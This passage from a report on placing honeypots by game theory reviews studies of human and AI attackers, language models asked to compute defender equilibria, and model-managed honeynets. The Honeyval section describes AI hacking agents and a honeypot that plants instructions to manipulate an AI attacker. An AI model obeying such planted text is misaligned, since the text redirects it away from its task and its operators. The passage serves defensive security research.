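In fact, the network contained no decoys. Reeves and Ashenden compared the routes with the positions that a Stackelberg placement algorithm would have chosen. Six decoys would have intercepted every route, whether planned before or after the warning. Five or fewer would have intercepted fewer of the routes planned after the warning than of those planned before it. This is one of the few tests of game-theoretic placement against professionals, but the professionals only planned their attacks and could not learn from the results.

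Reeves and Ashenden warn that even professionals may behave differently from criminals. Red-team members tend to treat an alert as the end of the exercise, while a criminal may know that overworked analysts dismiss many real alerts as false. If so, the penalty for touching a honeypot is smaller for a real intruder than these experiments suggest, and the defender needs more coverage to deter an attack.

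In the largest study of this kind, the Tularosa Study, 138 professional penetration testers spent a full day attacking a test network. The researchers varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether they mentioned deception to the participants. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), found that attackers' behaviour changed most when real decoys were combined with a warning. An owner who keeps quiet about honeypots may therefore lose part of their effect. But the study only compared networks with and without decoys, so it doesn't show where to put them or how often to move them.

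### Skilled attackers and fake flags

In a capture-the-flag contest, participants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, gave 18 people experienced in finding and exploiting software flaws three programs to attack. For each participant, they randomly left one program undefended, put one behind Snort (a filter for suspicious network traffic), and gave one a honey-patch. A honey-patch fixes the flaw but hides the fix by sending anyone who tries the exploit to a decoy copy of the program with a fake flag.

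| Defence | Attempts | Real flag captured | Fake flag captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Snort | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

Nobody who took a fake flag realised it until the researchers told them. One participant then managed to get out of the decoy.

The zero in the table is limited evidence that deception works, because an ordinary patch would also have closed the flaw. Bhambri and colleagues say that deception did better than patching, but they had no group with ordinary patches for comparison. The 12 fake flags are better evidence, because in two-thirds of attempts on honey-patched programs, a skilled attacker stayed in the decoy long enough to finish the exploit, and the defender could watch how they did it. In the other attempts, the participants mostly seem to have run out of time.

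Placement games usually assume that an attacker can't tell a honeypot from a real machine. The experiment supports this assumption when the decoy is good and the attacker makes a single visit of limited length. It doesn't test the equilibrium odds, because the researchers assigned the defences at random and each participant attacked each program only once. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019) argues that capture-the-flag contests rarely set out to measure how attackers think and behave, and that researchers also need controlled experiments.

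### AI agents as test attackers

These samples are small because skilled people are expensive and hard to recruit. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) uses AI hacking agents instead. Each agent gets a description of a web application and a goal, such as changing an administrator's password or deleting a database table. It isn't told whether the application is real or a honeypot, and it can report a honeypot and leave at any time.

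The agents also attack real, vulnerable versions of the 16 applications as a check on their abilities. The four agents in the main experiments succeeded in 59 to 99 percent of those attempts. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

Most of the honeypots use a language model to generate the application's responses. Vero and colleagues compared them with simple honeypots that follow fixed rules, and tried giving the language models extra instructions.

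| Honeypot | Average number of requests from the agent | How often the agent detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 30.7 | Most of the time |
| Language model imitating the application | 78.5 | 24% |
| Also tries to convince the attacker that the application is secure | 101.9 | 45% |
| Also tries to manipulate an AI attacker with planted instructions | 49.1 | 50% |

The third honeypot draws more requests, which give the defender more to learn from, but its detection rate is nearly twice as high. The fourth does worse on both requests and detection. Agents that detected a honeypot often pointed to slow replies or to responses that contradicted earlier ones. Gemini CLI detected more honeypots than the other agents, but it also mistook many real applications for honeypots. An attacker like that would pass up machines it could have broken into, which also helps the defender.

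These results suggest modelling a honeypot's disguise with a probability that the attacker sees through it, instead of the usual assumption that it either works or fails. If the attacker recognises a honeypot 24 percent of the time and leaves in time to attack another machine, a coverage of 0.5 stops them only 38 percent of the time. Vero and colleagues caution that human experts might behave differently from their agents, and that the results don't extend to large-scale attacks with no particular target. But they expect agents like these to carry out more and more real attacks, in which case the agents tested represent some real attackers as well as standing in for human ones.

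So far, Honeyval tests how convincing a honeypot is, not where to put it. The agent faces one application at a time, and every run is independent, so it can't learn a defender's habits. Agents could play the five-node game for thousands of rounds against LLR and against the correct equilibrium mix. This would test the two defences much more directly than the original experiment did.

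## Can language models compute the defender's equilibrium?

So far in this report, language models have served as test attackers and as the software behind a decoy. A network owner might also ask one where to put the honeypots. In the mobile network from the 2023 attack-graph study, the owner must solve a new game every time a node leaves, and the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of honeypots. In November 2026, Sayed and colleagues tested a possible shortcut: solve many games in advance and train a language model on the solutions. The model could then give the defender's probabilities for a new network without solving its game.

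### What the models had to do

Sayed and colleagues generated 270 random networks of 8 to 25 machines, each with one honeypot to place. They removed the intermediate machines one at a time and used linear programming to solve the game that remained. This gave 3,015 games, and they kept 1,524 for testing. The models received a description of the network, the possible placements and attack paths, and the payoff for each combination. They had to return a probability for every placement, and their score was the exploitability of those probabilities.

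In a small example from the paper, after one machine leaves, the attacker must go through a machine worth 30 to reach one of two targets worth 100 each. The defender gains ten times a machine's value for capturing the attacker there and loses five times its value if the attacker escapes.

| Defender's payoff | Attack on target A | Attack on target B |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot before the intermediate machine | −193 | −193 |
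| Honeypot before target A | 857 | −643 |
| Honeypot before target B | −643 | 857 |

The best defence splits the honeypot evenly between the two targets and averages 107 against either attack. If the defender protects A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, the attacker goes for A and the defender averages −118, so the exploitability is 225. (The paper prints these uneven odds as the correct answer, next to the value of 107 that belongs to the even split.)

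### How well did they do?

Sayed and colleagues tested ten models without extra training: six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and four proprietary ones. They then fine-tuned the open-weight models on the solver's answers.

| Method | Average exploitability | Valid answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 9 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (best) | 217 | 72% | 2.8 |
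| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 72% | 2.1 |
| Every placement equally likely | 480 | 100% | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (best without fine-tuning) | 511 | 57% | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned (worst after fine-tuning) | 522 | 31% | 2.2 |
| Honeypot on the most central links | 636 | 100% | under 0.001 |
| Intel Neural-Chat (worst without fine-tuning) | 867 | 9% | 5.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced exploitability by 19 to 64 percent for all six models, and five of them then beat uniform placement. None of the ten models beat uniform placement without fine-tuning. The best model's average payoff was −581, compared with −844 for uniform placement and −364 at equilibrium, so it closed a little over half the gap between uniform placement and equilibrium.

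### Which departures matter?

Many departures don't affect the game, because the machine wasn't on any attack path.

| Average exploitability | Machine was on an attack path | Machine was on no attack path |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 7 | 11 |
| Uniform placement | 451 | 497 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 433 | 91 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 480 | 128 |
| Other four fine-tuned models | 510 to 585 | 224 to 486 |

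Sayed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models which departures matter, because the open-weight models had done worse on irrelevant departures before fine-tuning. But almost all of the best model's advantage comes from departures after which the owner could have kept the old odds. When the departure did change the attack paths, the best model beat uniform placement by only 4 percent, and the other five did worse than uniform placement.

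The models may also have memorized some of the answers. Sayed and colleagues split the solved games at random between training and test sets, so games from the same network could appear in both. On average, each network produced about seven games in which the missing machine was on no attack path. These games share the same attack paths and equilibrium, and about a third of them went into training, so a model could often have reused an answer from its training data. A test on entirely new networks would show how much this helped.

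### Why training loss was a poor guide

Fine-tuning minimises a loss that measures how well the model predicts the text of the solver's answer, which is only loosely related to exploitability. In the two-target example, where the right odds are 0.50 and 0.50, an answer of 0.49 and 0.51 gets three digits wrong but has an exploitability of only 15, while an answer of 0.90 and 0.10 gets two digits wrong and has an exploitability of 600.

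The models' loss on validation examples, which they didn't train on, was lowest after 17 to 27 of the 50 passes through the training data, then rose by 22 to 41 percent. Such a rise is normally a reason to stop training early, but the models were less exploitable at the end of training than when validation loss was lowest. Of the six models, the one with the highest final validation loss was the least exploitable, and the one with the lowest was the second most exploitable. With so few models, this reversal could be due to chance.

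One remedy is to train on exploitability directly. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, using zero-sum tables with no story attached. They trained a model on tables with two or three actions per side and tested it on larger ones. A table counted as solved if at least one of four attempts had low exploitability. On tables with five actions per side, three runs trained on exploitability solved 58, 40 and 14 percent, while runs trained on a solver's answers averaged 61 percent. Exploitability may therefore be better for choosing between trained models than for training them.

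### Invalid answers

A valid answer gives each placement a non-negative probability, and the probabilities add up to one. More than a quarter of the best model's answers were invalid, and Sayed and colleagues deliberately didn't correct them. This makes the averages hard to interpret. The equilibrium payoff is usually negative, so an invalid answer of all zeros, which places no honeypot, would score better than the equilibrium. For one model without fine-tuning, a measure of distance that can't exceed 1 for valid answers averaged 115, so at least some invalid answers affected the results.

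Sayed and colleagues regard invalid answers as the main obstacle, and suggest forcing the model to produce a proper list of probabilities. This would help, but Nie and colleagues found that valid answers can still be bad. They trained a model to write out intermediate steps. For tables with 12 actions per side, 93 percent of its answers were valid, but it solved only 4 percent of the tables.

### Is a language model faster?

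In these experiments, every language model was slower than the solver, taking 1.3 to 20.5 seconds compared with 0.1. The claim that language models are faster rests on a theorem about larger problems. Sayed and colleagues show that the ratio of the solver's time to the model's grows without limit as the network grows, and exponentially with the number of honeypots. They assume that the model's input is only a description of the network and its output is only the nonzero probabilities, usually three to five of them.

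The tested models took the payoffs as input, so somebody still had to build the payoff table. Their output still listed every honeypot placement. The theorem concerns only how long the model takes to answer and doesn't guarantee that the answer is any good.

The theorem also compares the model with a slow method that has the solver list every honeypot placement. This payoff formula requires only one coverage probability per link, and the double-oracle method can add attack paths as needed.

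### Would stronger models do better?

The proprietary models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. These are small, cheap models, well behind the strongest of late 2026, and none of the models in the study could call a solver. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models could do, particularly if they can write and run a short linear program.

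*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) tested newer models on computer-generated card games. In 27 games small enough to solve exactly, ten models played against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move as good as any alternative against that opponent in 99.1 percent of its decisions.

A strategy that breaks even against an equilibrium opponent may still be unsafe, because that opponent doesn't exploit predictable play. In the two-server game, an owner who always covers the database loses 3/4 a day to an attacker who plays the equilibrium odds, the same as an owner who randomises correctly. The loss rises to 1 a day only when the attacker notices the habit. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models generally didn't randomise as the equilibrium does, and that the strongest almost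 always gave the same answer in the same situation. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models' deviations, assuming the models' other moves follow the equilibrium.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) looked at this problem more closely, using six models that included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. In a sample of their reasoning, several models worked out the correct mix but then argued for a single action. In a separate task, Foster told each model to choose between two options with given probabilities. When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always picked the option with the higher probability. An owner who asked one of them every morning to put the honeypot on the database with probability 3/4 would find it there nearly every day.

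Giving the models a random-number tool reduced their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. But in a game where the models also had to choose the odds, an opponent could still have exploited four of the six models, partly because some often didn't use the tool. A model can help choose the odds for placing a honeypot, but an ordinary random-number generator should use those odds to pick the location.

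### Keeping the solver

Another approach is to have a solver compute the equilibrium and give the result to the language model. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues built such a system for AI agents in security exercises. One model draws an attack graph from the agent's log. A solver finds the equilibrium of a game on that graph in under five milliseconds, and the system adds a summary of the result to the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats as the agent works.

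In a simulated break-in, the agent succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts without guidance, 3 of 15 when a fixed template turned the solver's output into a summary, and 6 of 14 when a language model wrote the summary. If guidance made no difference, a gap as large as that between the first and last groups would still arise about one time in nine. No group received a model-written summary without the equilibrium, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the game theory from the effect of a good summary.

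The system also played contests in which each team attacks the other and defends its own machines. These are the results against a team without guidance, with ties making up the rest:

| Who received guidance | First contest: won / lost | Second contest: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defending agent only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
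| Both, with a shared graph | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

In both contests, guidance for the defender alone won more matches than it lost, while guidance for the attacker alone lost more than it won. A shared graph barely came out ahead in the first contest, and judging by the percentages, each result comes from only about 20 matches. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for a security company, nevertheless call the shared graph a breakthrough.

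The accuracy of the solver's answer depends on the accuracy of the graph. The models found 70 to 90 percent of the nodes that human experts identified. The system also estimates an attacker's effort partly from the length of the log. The 2d bound from an earlier section limits the damage from slightly wrong payoffs, but not from an attack path that the model left out.

A model with access to a solver's results may also fail to reproduce them. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) turned a poker solver's output into short rules and gave them to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' odds and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. An owner who already has the solver's odds should therefore use them directly.

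### Letting a model manage the honeypots

In *Towards Agentic Honeynet Configuration*, Mirra, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a different job, choosing which decoy service to show an attacker. Their network has a pool of four or six services but can show only one at a time. After each round, the model reads the security alerts, estimates how far the attacker has got, and chooses the next service. The goal is to keep the attacker busy for as long as possible and learn from what they do.

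The March 2026 trial consisted of 81 simulated runs with three language models and scripted attackers. A run counted as a success if the attacker completed every stage of the attack inside the decoys.

| Pool of services | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Four, all of interest to some attacker | 27 of 27 |
| Four, two of interest | 23 of 27 |
| Six, two of interest | 18 of 27 |

The model gpt-oss-120b kept attackers engaged most often but was the worst at judging how far they had got. It kept them engaged in 25 of 27 runs, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. For tracking the attack, it scored 50 to 59 percent, while GPT-4.1 scored 74 to 89 percent. It often assumed that an attacker was close to finishing and happened to leave the right service in place.

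Mirra and colleagues report no comparison with a defender that doesn't use a language model. A simple rule would be to keep showing a service while someone is attacking it and otherwise move on to the next. With six services and an attack of five stages, this rule should need about ten rounds per attacker. The simulation allowed 20, so the rule might have done as well as the language models.

The trial also provides little evidence about real intruders. Mirra and colleagues are still working on a test in a live network, and *SoK* found only incremental progress in real deployments of honeypots that use language models. The scripted attackers in the simulation never tried to mislead the defender, but a real intruder could fake interest in one service to influence which one the model shows next, much as the thief pretended to be a vandal.
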